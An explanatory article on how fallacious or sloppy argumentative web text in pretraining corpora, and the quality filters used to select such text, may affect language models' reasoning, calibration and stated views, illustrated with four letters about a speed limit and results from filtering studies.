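# How low-quality argumentative writing in training data affects language models' reasoning, confidence and stated opinions

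## What counts as a bad argument, and how models learn from text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from existing text. Much of that text comes from the web, and a good part of the web is people arguing in opinion columns, forum threads, student essays and comments under news stories. Many of those arguments are bad. A model trained on them might reason worse, state its answers with more confidence than its accuracy warrants, or repeat the opinions that appeared most often. Developers also filter out text that looks poor before training, which may remove some viewpoints more than others.

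*Critical Thinking for Language Models* (Betz, Voigt and Richardson, 2020) attributed the poor results of the models of the day on reasoning tests to the text they were trained on. It argued that people reason poorly and that their writing is full of fallacies. Models were already known to reproduce the gender and racial biases of their training data, and Betz and his colleagues thought they would pick up flawed reasoning in the same way. Testing that idea takes some care, because "bad argument" can mean several things and because a model goes through several rounds of training.

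### From web text to assistant

A model handles text as a string of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over a pretraining corpus, a huge collection of documents, most of them web pages. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token the writer actually used becomes a little more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, the procedure pushes down this quantity:

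−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model gave to the second token after the first, and so on. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or whether a conclusion follows from its reasons. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates bad reasoning with the sentence "His dog bit me, so all dogs are vicious." In training, "vicious" counts as the correct continuation of "so all dogs are" because it is the next word in the text.

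A base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining but not the later stages, produces plausible text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that any valid reasoning in that text is a coincidental by-product. They think a better corpus would not remove the problem, because good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose. In one open corpus they found a passage demonstrating a common mistake in supply-and-demand reasoning, and another showing how someone might reach a wrong solution to a Bayesian inference problem. A model that has learned this pattern could continue "Answer:" with a wrong answer and an explanation of why it is wrong.

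Next-token training doesn't reward valid logic in itself, but a model can still learn to complete valid arguments if its training text contains them. Betz and colleagues took GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, and continued training it with the same objective on artificial paragraphs containing valid deductive arguments. These arguments used only three simple forms, but afterwards the model could also complete the conclusions of more complex ones.

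Continual pretraining is further next-token training of an already trained model on new text. Developers now include a planned stage of it in their training recipes and call it mid-training, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training", which is about right. Mid-training uses much less text than pretraining. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for mid-training. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training.

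Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, usually scoring only its predictions of the response. They may then train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, or let it attempt tasks and reward successful attempts. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, an automatic verifier scores outcomes in areas such as search and scientific reasoning. These training goals differ from producing plausible web text, and Chan and colleagues warn against assuming that findings about base models hold for assistants, so it matters which kind of model a study tested.

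Nobody seems to have a good overall figure for how much of a corpus is argument, but the amount of political text gives some idea of the scale. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from four corpora used before post-training, leaving out the collections of code and mathematics, and classified an average of 5.4% as leaning left or right. Even a small share of several trillion tokens is a lot of text. Not all of that text gives reasons, though, and many arguments have nothing to do with left and right.

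### What makes an argument good or bad

Researchers in computational argumentation, the field that builds software to find and assess arguments, have mostly settled on a scheme from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. It draws on logic, rhetoric and the study of discussion, and it divides quality accordingly:

- **Cogency** is the logical part. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion, and together give enough support to draw it.
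- **Effectiveness** is the rhetorical part: whether the writing persuades its audience. Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and the order of the material all count here.
- **Reasonableness** concerns the contribution to the discussion. The writing should help to resolve the issue, in a way the audience can accept, and should answer the objections one could expect.

Cogency is the part of argument quality that matters most to whether bad arguments harm a model's reasoning, so "argument quality" on its own will mean how well the reasons support the claim. A fallacy is a recognised pattern of argument in which the reasons don't support the claim. In the scheme, every fallacy violates at least one requirement of a good argument. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 83 papers, therefore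 treats avoiding fallacies as a minimal standard, which an argument can meet and still be weak.

Quality in this sense is different from truth. People often give bad arguments for true claims, and a careful argument can reach a false conclusion if the available evidence was misleading. The definition of cogency requires premises to be rationally worthy of belief rather than true, because it is often unclear whether a premise in a public dispute is true.

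Popularity is no better as a measure of an argument's quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues repeat a warning from the argumentation literature that popularity often doesn't match merit. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, give the example of fake news, where an argument from wrong premises can succeed with readers even though its intrinsic quality is low. Persuasiveness also depends heavily on who is reading. Two studies in the 2024 survey found that the audience's traits, such as political and religious ideology, often mattered more than the argument's language.

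Polishing a text can make it look much better while leaving its reasons largely unchanged. When Huber and Niklaus asked language models to improve argumentative essays, the models mostly shortened the texts, chose longer words and merged sentences. They rarely added or deleted whole sentences. Ratings of persuasiveness and coherence rose, but those ratings also came from language models.

Clear writing tends to go with cogent argument, but only loosely. For the 2017 study, three annotators scored short texts from an online debate portal, and all three judged 304 of the texts to be arguments. On cogency, 150 of these received the lowest of three scores and only 23 the highest. Arguments on the portal as a whole were probably less cogent, because half of the sample came from texts that earlier readers had ranked most convincing. On clarity, only 42 received the lowest score and 71 the highest.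 The correlation between cogency and clarity was 0.41, on a scale where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together.

Cogency and effectiveness were much more strongly correlated, at 0.81. This may be because good reasons persuade, or because annotators found it hard to call an argument illogical after finding it convincing. All three annotators gave the same score for cogency in only 40% of cases. Any label of "good argument" or "bad argument" in a training experiment has the same uncertainty.

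### Four texts about a speed limit

Suppose four residents write to a city council in favor of lowering the speed limit. Their letters are roughly equal in length and share the same conclusion, so it is equally true or false in all four.

**(a) Sound and polished.** The city should lower the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h and enforce it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 30 takes little more than a third of the distance it takes from 50, and any collision that still happens is less violent. Journeys will take slightly longer, but few drivers spend more than a minute or two on these streets.

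**(b) Sound but sloppy.** they shoud drop the limit on side streets from 50 to 30 and actualy enforce it. breaking distance goes up w the SQUARE of ur speed so at 30 u stop in like a third of the distance, and if u still hit someone its not as hard. yeah trips take abit longer but ur only on those streets a minute or 2 anyway

**(c) Fallacious but polished.** To protect our children, the city should lower the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 km/h and enforce it. Last month a motorist travelling at 50 on Mill Lane did not see a child on the crossing and stopped only inches away. That incident shows that this city's motorists do not watch the road at 50.

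**(d) Fallacious and sloppy.** they shoud drop the limit on side streets from 50 to 30 and actualy enforce it. last month some guy doing 50 on mill lane didnt even SEE a kid on the crossing, stopped like inches away!! so thats drivers in this town for u, at 50 none of them look were there going. kids here need a lower limit, how is this still a debate

Texts (c) and (d) commit the same fallacy, hasty generalization, as does the sentence about the dog. One inattentive driver is very weak evidence about drivers in general. The incident on Mill Lane may well have happened as described, so a fact-checker could find no errors in the account and the argument would still fail. Text (d) might also get the most upvotes of the four.

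"Sound" here means cogent. Texts (a) and (b) give strong, relevant reasons, and both answer the obvious objection about travel time. Only one of the 304 debate texts got the top score for answering objections.

To measure how bad reasoning affects a model, a researcher would train one copy on many texts like (a) and another on many texts like (c), then compare them. Comparing (a) with (d) instead would mix the effect of the fallacy with the effect of the spelling. But that comparison is closer to what a developer gets from a quality filter, a rule or model that decides which documents enter the corpus, because such filters tend to score how a document looks and what it resembles. Even comparing (a) with (c) is imperfect, because (a) contains some physics and (c) a story about a child, so the two copies would also learn different facts.

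### What researchers measure, and three kinds of evidence

Three properties of the trained model matter for the comparison. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Reasoning consistency means drawing the same conclusion from the same premises when only the wording, order or subject changes. A stated view is the position a model takes on a contested question, measured over many wordings because a single answer may depend on the phrasing.

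The evidence that links these properties to training text comes in three kinds, and they differ a lot in strength.

**Correlation** is the easiest method to use. Researchers measure a property of the corpus and the corresponding property of the model, then check whether the two vary together. Ceron and colleagues compared positions on eight policy issues, putting each of 239 political statements to the models in 72 versions and sampling 30 answers to each. The positions in the training documents and those of the models correlated at 0.88 on average. That is high, but each correlation is calculated from only eight points, and the corpora used before post-training also correlated with one another at 0.96. A model would therefore probably match a corpus it never trained on almost as well as its own. The researchers call the result "associative rather than causal". They also measured only which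 side a document takes, not how well it argues.

**Tracing** starts from one output and works back to the training documents that influenced it. The best-known tools are influence functions, which estimate how a model's prediction would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model. Retraining once per document would take far too much computation, so influence functions approximate the effect using gradients, which show how training on each example would change the model's parameters.

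In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the approximation finds the right text. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact linking two names, and trained small models with and without the sentences that contained it. For the cases that only the full model got right, they examined the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential. With the best method, up to 86% of those sentences had the property for one construction, but only 30% for another, on which a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the figure never exceeded 35%. Most of the remaining sentences were loosely related. For a fact about Paris and France, a typical one mentioned only Paris.

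A fallacy is harder to trace to its source than a construction or a fact. If a tracing method links a model's poor argument about speed limits to text (d), it may do so only because both use words about streets and drivers. *DataDignity* (2026), a study of methods that match outputs to likely source documents, similarly treats a high-ranked document as evidence that the source supports the output, "not a definitive causal claim". Tracing is useful for suggesting which documents to examine more closely.

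Controlled training can show cause and effect. Researchers alter the training text, train again with everything else kept as equal as they can, and compare the results. Sindlinger and colleagues trained paired models this way. When they removed sentences containing words like "anymore" that normally need a negative nearby, accuracy on that rule fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing. Removing the sentences that stated particular facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four points, from around 20%. Models evidently learn some things from text that a simple search won't find, and the same could well be true of bad reasoning. The models were also tiny by current standards, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

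Most experiments, including most of the controlled ones, compare posts that differ in length, popularity, truth or formality rather than in argument quality itself. *Shape of Thought* (2025) shows that a wrong answer, for example, is a poor label for a bad argument. Training on step-by-step solutions written by stronger models improved reasoning even when every solution ended in a wrong answer, and it could beat training on solutions written by people. One explanation the paper offers is that many of the steps were still valid. The experiment by Betz and colleagues is limited in a different way, because it added valid arguments to a model's training but removed no bad ones.

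Ryu and colleagues came closer by training models to break an argument down into its premises and conclusion, varying whether the training set included fallacious arguments while keeping its size the same. Including them lowered later scores on a group of reasoning and argument tests. The researchers attributed this to the tests containing few fallacies, so the lower scores may reflect a mismatch between the training set and the tests more than any damage to reasoning. Their models were also given the fallacious argument as input and learned to produce an analysis of it, whereas in pretraining a model would learn to produce text (c) itself, word by word.

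## How quality filters score argumentative text

Before training on web pages, developers usually extract the text, apply simple rules, remove copies and often give each document a quality score, keeping only those that score above a cut-off. Each of the four letters about the speed limit would have to get through these steps to reach a pretraining corpus. No commonly used filter tests whether one inattentive driver is good evidence about drivers in general.

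### From web page to corpus

FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from Hugging Face, has one of the best-documented pipelines. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built it from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describe the process in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They tested each step of the pipeline by training small models on its output.

Before quality filtering, an extraction program tries to remove a web page's menus, ads and legal notices and keep only the text people came to read. Arguments in comment sections can get lost at this step, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that some text from public discussion pages survives both extraction and the filters that follow.

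A blocklist then removes adult sites, a language classifier keeps pages that score at least 0.65 for English, and older rules remove pages with too much repetition or an unusual number of words. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps.

The next step removes duplicates. The pipeline breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and compares compact fingerprints of them. If two documents share a proportion s of their sequences, the chance that the pipeline matches them is

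1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The pipeline has a 92% chance of flagging two documents as duplicates when they share 80% of their sequences, and about a 5% chance when they share half. It therefore keeps roughly one copy per snapshot of a petition posted on a thousand websites, but if a thousand people make the same bad argument in their own words, it will probably keep nearly all of their versions.

Finally, Penedo and colleagues added their own rules, which drop a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters. They found these thresholds by comparing a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot. The worse version had more ads, keyword lists and badly formatted text.

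Rules tuned on that contrast have little to do with reasoning, but they do affect which arguments are kept. Letters (b) and (d) are each a single line with no full stop at the end, so as separate pages they would fail the punctuation rule, while (a) and (c) would pass. A thread of very short replies could fail the rule on line length. C4, an older corpus, also discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad words," so one angry comment could cause an article and all its other comments to be discarded.

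### What the scorers reward

FineWeb has no quality score beyond these rules. Many developers add one, and the oldest kind measures how closely a page resembles a set of reference texts. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI trained a classifier to recognize pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and WebText. WebText consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), so even this early definition of quality was partly based on popularity.

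Another approach uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for some reference model to predict. It takes the quantity that pretraining pushes down, averages it over the tokens and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(L / T)

where L is that quantity and T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The reference model is often a simple one that predicts each word from the few words before it. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) lists many projects that use such a model, KenLM, because it is so cheap to run. The makers of the corpus CC-100 trained one on Wikipedia and kept the web text that it found easy to predict.

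*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that selecting text with a high likelihood under a language model favors simple and repetitive writing. A stock fallacy in familiar words could easily score higher than an original argument. Under a larger model, a text's likelihood had a correlation of 0.50 with separate ratings of its writing style and almost none with ratings of the expertise it required.

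Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), compared several scorers and got the best results from a simple classifier. It uses fastText, a lightweight program that works from single words and pairs of neighboring words. Its good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, an artificial dataset of instructions and responses for training assistants, and from top-scoring answers on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its bad examples were ordinary web pages. The researchers kept the 10% of documents it scored highest.

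*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that those good examples are mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, and that the Reddit answers among them were selected by karma. A high score therefore means roughly that a text resembles a popular explanation. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined documents that a classifier of this design gave a 0% probability of being good, and found that many were well-formed and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text outside the question-and-answer format, as low quality. Newspaper opinion columns probably get low scores too, however good their arguments.

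FineWeb-Edu, a 1.3-trillion-token subset of FineWeb, relies on a written rubric instead. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the ratings and kept every page that scored at least 3.

A page earns its third point if it is coherent and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula." The rubric mentions reasoning only at the fifth point, for pages that follow "detailed reasoning," so a page can pass without containing any. It doesn't mention accuracy. The small model that scores pages handles at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so it may score a long essay by its opening unless someone splits the text.

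Everyday argument seems to score poorly under this rubric. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 29.9 on a sample of Reddit text, compared with 23.8 for one trained on FineWeb. On Wikipedia articles about logic, the FineWeb-Edu model did slightly better, at 13.4 compared with 14.3. Much Reddit text isn't argument, so these results are only a rough indication.

For QuRating, Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare texts two at a time, because it ranked documents more reliably that way than when it graded them one by one. They used four questions:

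- "Which text has a more polished and beautiful writing style?"
- "Which text contains more facts and trivia?"
- "Which text has more educational value?"
- "Which text requires greater expertise and prerequisite knowledge to understand it?"

A smaller model then learned to give each text a rating s for each question, so that text B beats text A with probability σ(s_B − s_A). The function σ converts any number into a probability, and a text rated 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of beating it.

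Wettig and colleagues preferred to draw documents at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(s/τ), rather than use a strict cut-off. At their preferred setting, τ = 2, a document rated one standard deviation above another is only about 1.65 times as likely to be picked on a given draw, so weak arguments are still included, but less often.

The question about educational value comes closest to rewarding good reasoning, since it gives "step-by-step reasoning" as an example of what to look for. But it doesn't require the steps to be valid. Some texts also scored highly because they were about schools or universities, although they taught the reader nothing.

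Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much presentation alone can raise a score. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar classifiers rose by slightly more. About 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, failed a cut-off of 3 before the rewrite and passed it afterward.

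The experiment varied style and layout and did not directly measure how well a page argues. Some of the rewritten pages may also have been clearer. But rewriting could presumably raise the score of a fallacious argument as much as that of a sound one.

Part of the problem is the language model ratings that the small classifiers learn to copy. When human raters applied the FineWeb-Edu rubric to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers chose pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

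### What a classifier's score means

For classifiers that compare good examples with ordinary web text, a short formula shows what the score measures. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from the good set and from the pool, the large body of text that developers want to filter. Suppose also that it separates the two as well as possible. Its score for a text x is then

score(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x))

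where p_good(x) is how likely the text is in the good set and p_pool(x) is how likely it is in the pool. A text that is three times as likely among the good examples scores 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, whether or not its reasoning holds. One that is nine times as likely scores 0.9.

Soundness can still affect scores indirectly. If sound arguments are more common in the good set than in the pool, a perfect classifier would give them higher scores. Real classifiers use much cruder features, such as word pairs or a numerical summary of the document. Letter (a) says that braking distance "grows with the square of speed." Changing "grows" to "shrinks" would ruin the argument but alter only two word pairs, so a fastText score would hardly change.

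The score also depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. A text that is very typical of the good set scores only 0.5 if it is equally typical of the pool, while a text that is rare in both can score 0.75. The filter therefore favors documents that are unlike most of the web, and these aren't always the documents most like the good set.

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested whether this matters in practice. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and was on the program of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. They used RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, as the pool. They tried several good sets, including the mix of OpenHermes and Reddit answers, a larger set of instructions and answers called OpenOrca, and a collection of knowledge-heavy web text called KnowledgePile.

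For each good set, the researchers trained a classifier, kept different top-scoring fractions of the pool, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the text they kept. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, and how well it predicted the text of the good set.

Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but prediction of the good set usually improved at first and then got worse. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the good set, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted it less well than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. The exception was the filter that used ARC-Easy questions as the good set, where both measures kept improving.

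To find out why, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten parts by the classifier's scores. Stricter filtering steadily improved prediction of the top-scoring part and sharply worsened prediction of the lowest-scoring one. In effect, the classifier also filters the good set, favoring the parts that look least like ordinary web text, which happened to be more similar to the science test.

Another experiment tested the common belief that developers would skip filtering if they had enough good text. The team used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the pool, which gave them a new good set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with the set as its good examples, and a model trained on the top 1% of what that classifier selected scored 53.8%.

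The team also proposed a test of whether a filter measures quality in any general sense. If it does, a model trained on the best text should predict the worse text better than a model trained on the worse text itself. This mostly held when the researchers made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when classifier scores determined which text was worse. They concluded that classifier-based filtering "should only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations," meaning benchmarks.

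The study varied the good set and the strictness of the filter. It used small models, and most of its results come from a single science test. None of the experiments involved argument quality, but the mechanism should apply to opinion writing too. A classifier that separates good-set text from ordinary web text may well respond to the register of an argument, since that task doesn't specifically require it to assess the logic.

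### How the four letters would probably fare

Nobody has run the speed-limit letters through these scorers, so the rankings below are inferences from how each scorer works. They assume every letter has already passed the simple rules.

| Scorer | Likely order, highest first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to Wikipedia and books | (a), (c), (b), (d) | Formal, correct prose |
| Low perplexity under a Wikipedia model | (a) and (c), then (b) and (d) | Misspellings are hard to predict |
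| DCLM's fastText classifier | (a), (b), (c), (d) | (a) and (b) explain something |
| FineWeb-Edu rating | (a), (b), (c), (d) | Some physics in (a) and (b) |
| QuRating, writing style | (a), (c), (b), (d) | Polish |
| QuRating, facts and trivia | Unclear | General physics against a specific incident |
| QuRating, educational value | (a), (b), (c), (d) | Explanation with reasons |
| QuRating, required expertise | (a), (b), (c), (d) | Physics |

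Letter (a) ranks first or joint first under nearly every scorer, but this isn't very informative because the letter is both sound and polished. It is more useful to compare (b), which is sound but sloppy, with (c), which is fallacious but polished. Scorers that reward formal prose would rank (c) higher, while those that reward explanation would probably favor (b), though its poor spelling could erase that lead.

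Even when (b) scores higher, it does so because it contains an explanation. The score would probably stay about the same if the writer had claimed, in the same chatty tone, that cars stop faster at higher speeds because the brakes get more air. Explanations may well contain better reasoning than anecdotes on average, in which case filtering with these scorers would incidentally improve the arguments in a corpus somewhat.

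FineWeb-Edu's filter might reject all four letters, because a letter to a city council isn't teaching material. Even (a) would probably get one or two points out of five. DCLM's filter keeps only a tenth of its documents and might reject all four as well. The main effect of strict filtering on opinion writing may therefore be to reduce the amount in the corpus, both good and bad.

### Could a filter judge the argument itself?

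Some recent corpora come with a score for reasoning. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, labeled a corpus of 627 billion tokens with 25 quality measures, including one they call "reasoning." For that measure, they had Llama 3.3 70B rate 500,000 documents from 0 to 5 and trained a small model to reproduce the ratings, much as Penedo and colleagues did.

The rubric gives points for depth and complexity. A text earns its third point for "multiple reasoning steps" and its fourth for "multi-layered logical reasoning and in-depth analysis." None of the five points depends on whether one step follows from another, so a long and intricate conspiracy theory might score very well. A separate measure, professionalism, mentions accuracy, but its points depend mostly on how much expertise a reader needs.

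The ratings don't seem to capture complexity very well either. Zhuang and colleagues give an example for each score. The text with a 5 for reasoning is a review of a jazz album, and the one with a 4 is a news report about a student who died while hopping trains. They report that 14% of documents got a 5, about twice as many as got a 3 or a 4. The small model scored about 90% on held-out documents, but that score measures agreement with Llama's ratings and is little evidence of whether either model recognizes reasoning.

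A filter for argument quality would need a rater that can tell a cogent argument from a bad one. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) assembled 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets and tested eleven language models on them. For most tasks it reports an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 0.66 on tasks about perspective, such as deciding whether an argument is for or against a proposal, and 0.56 on reasoning tasks, which include spotting fallacies. Its lowest score across the five groups was 0.48, on tasks about argument quality. That is poor, given that several of these tasks have only two possible answers. Larger models did much better than smaller ones at some other skills, but size helped least with argument quality.

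GPT-4.1 scored 0.50 on one of the tasks, which uses the 2017 ratings from Wachsmuth and colleagues. Their annotators often disagreed, so some of the shortfall must come from the labels, since a model can't consistently match people who disagree.

Other errors clearly came from the models. When Mistral-22B was asked whether one argument was better or worse than another, it answered "better" in 89% of 3,000 comparisons. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 93%. On tasks with a scale, it chose the middle label 83% of the time. To guard against this sort of bias in QuRating, Wettig and colleagues presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. The same method would make Mistral's judgments fairer but leave most pairs close to a tie.

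Models' scores on identifying fallacies varied by task. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87 at recognizing personal attacks and 0.51 at choosing the right name from a list of 13 fallacies. It scored below 0.1 at finding fallacies in election debates, though that task also required marking exactly where each one began and ended. Models sometimes missed appeals to emotion because they relied on the logical structure of a sentence. One model classified a sentence about abandoned pets as a "fallacy of relevance," but it was labeled in the dataset as an appeal to emotion.

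A filter would have to separate fallacious text from sound text and from the many pages that contain no argument. Naming the wrong fallacy would matter less than missing one or flagging text that has none. In the task with 13 fallacy names, the model is given text known to contain a fallacy and only has to name it, so the task doesn't measure how well the model detects fallacies.

Some results are encouraging. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, correctly identified a faulty generalization in an example where a speaker decides that a meteorologist is unreliable because of one wrong forecast. Letters (c) and (d) contain the same fallacy. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old, and current models would probably do better on most of these tasks.

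Running a large model over a whole corpus would be very expensive. Even FineWeb-Edu's small classifier needed 6,000 hours on high-end chips to score FineWeb. Developers could reduce the cost as they did for educational value, by having a strong model rate a few hundred thousand arguments and training a small model to reproduce its ratings. The small model would have to recognize a bad inference from a few hundred words, which is much harder than recognizing a textbook.

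## What discarding low-scoring text does to a model's ability

Filtering out low-scoring text can improve a model even if the scores don't measure how good an argument is. Whether filtering helps depends heavily on compute, the amount of calculation available for training.

### Filtering on a limited budget

The best-known result in favor of filtering comes from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of pages rated useful for teaching. Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 350 billion tokens each. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, rose from 33% with plain FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. Scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, another web corpus, needed about 300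 billion.

Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, describe this as 38 billion filtered tokens matching 350 billion unfiltered ones. That slightly overstates the result, because the "unfiltered" FineWeb text had already passed through FineWeb's own filtering rules, so the comparison is between light and strict filtering. None of these models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU.

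Messmer and her colleagues built similar filters for other languages and matched the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the tokens. But the examples of good text they used to train the filters included MMLU questions, so the filters favored pages that resembled the test. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, argues that DCLM's classifier would increase the share of leaked test questions in a corpus. The researchers hid 35 benchmark documents among nearly 100,000 web pages and ranked everything with four classifiers.

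More recently, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) found modest gains from filtering in *TBDFiltering*. They grouped similar pages, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate samples from the groups, and kept the pages in the groups that scored best. They trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens. Across eight tests, the filter raised accuracy by 1% to 5% in relative terms, so a score of 50% would become 52.5% at most.

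The researchers also tried FineWeb-Edu's classifier. It raised ARC scores by 11% on average, but the other seven scores changed by about 1% or less in either direction, and MMLU fell slightly. They point out that Penedo and colleagues used a different model and a different length of training. Still, one would expect a filter that selects school material to help mainly with school science. These experiments changed topic, register and format at once, and few of the test questions require a model to assess an argument.

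### When the good text runs out

Stricter filtering doesn't always help, even when there is plenty of text. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tightened a filter like GPT-3's while keeping the amount of training text constant. Scores on a range of tests rose at first and then fell. Gao attributed the fall to the pages that passed the strictest filters, which had the superficial features that the classifier scored highly but were not especially good. In Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments, accuracy mostly kept rising, but it dipped under the strictest filtering when the good set consisted of mathematical web pages.

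If developers have a lot of compute, a strict filter may leave so little text that they have to train on it many times over, and the model starts to memorize it. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a budget of 1.6 billion tokens and found that one pass over unfiltered web text gave better results than 32 passes over a strictly filtered set of 50 million tokens. The filtered text was better when both were repeated equally often, so the best choice is probably a looser filter and fewer repeats.

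The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Ordinary small models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm, but mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern at larger scale. Training only on the top quality tier fell behind after about 10²¹ operations, while keeping the lower tiers and labeling their quality worked better.

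### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. For each collection of text D, they looked for the best result that any model size M and any number of training steps N could achieve:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

The loss, averaged per token, is the quantity pretraining reduces, so lower is better. They measured it on held-out text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of artificial textbooks and stories.

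They couldn't afford to do this with all of Common Crawl, so they took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the version that DCLM's makers had prepared. They then ran five filters on it:

| Filter | What it checks | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Whether the page is in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
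| Stop words | At least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to beat any of the first four filters. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it beat all five filters after enough training, and this happened sooner in larger models. The lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

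Because 14 million tokens might be far too little for a model of that size, the researchers also tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still did better. The broader objection about scarcity still applies, since all of these models had very little text for their size. The experiment was meant to imitate a future in which compute is plentiful and new text is scarce.

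The researchers then deliberately made the sample worse, in one test by adding documents of random letter strings. In another, they added new web pages with each page's words shuffled, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. These additions clearly hurt the smallest model. But 330-million-parameter models trained on the mixes with shuffled pages eventually did better than one trained on the clean sample, after about 11 billion training tokens, except with the mix that had the most shuffled text.

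Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words belong together. For example, "France" and "Paris" appear in the same document even after shuffling breaks up the sentence around them. But the researchers found that models trained with shuffled pages were worse at predicting the first word of a document, because no earlier words show whether the page is shuffled.

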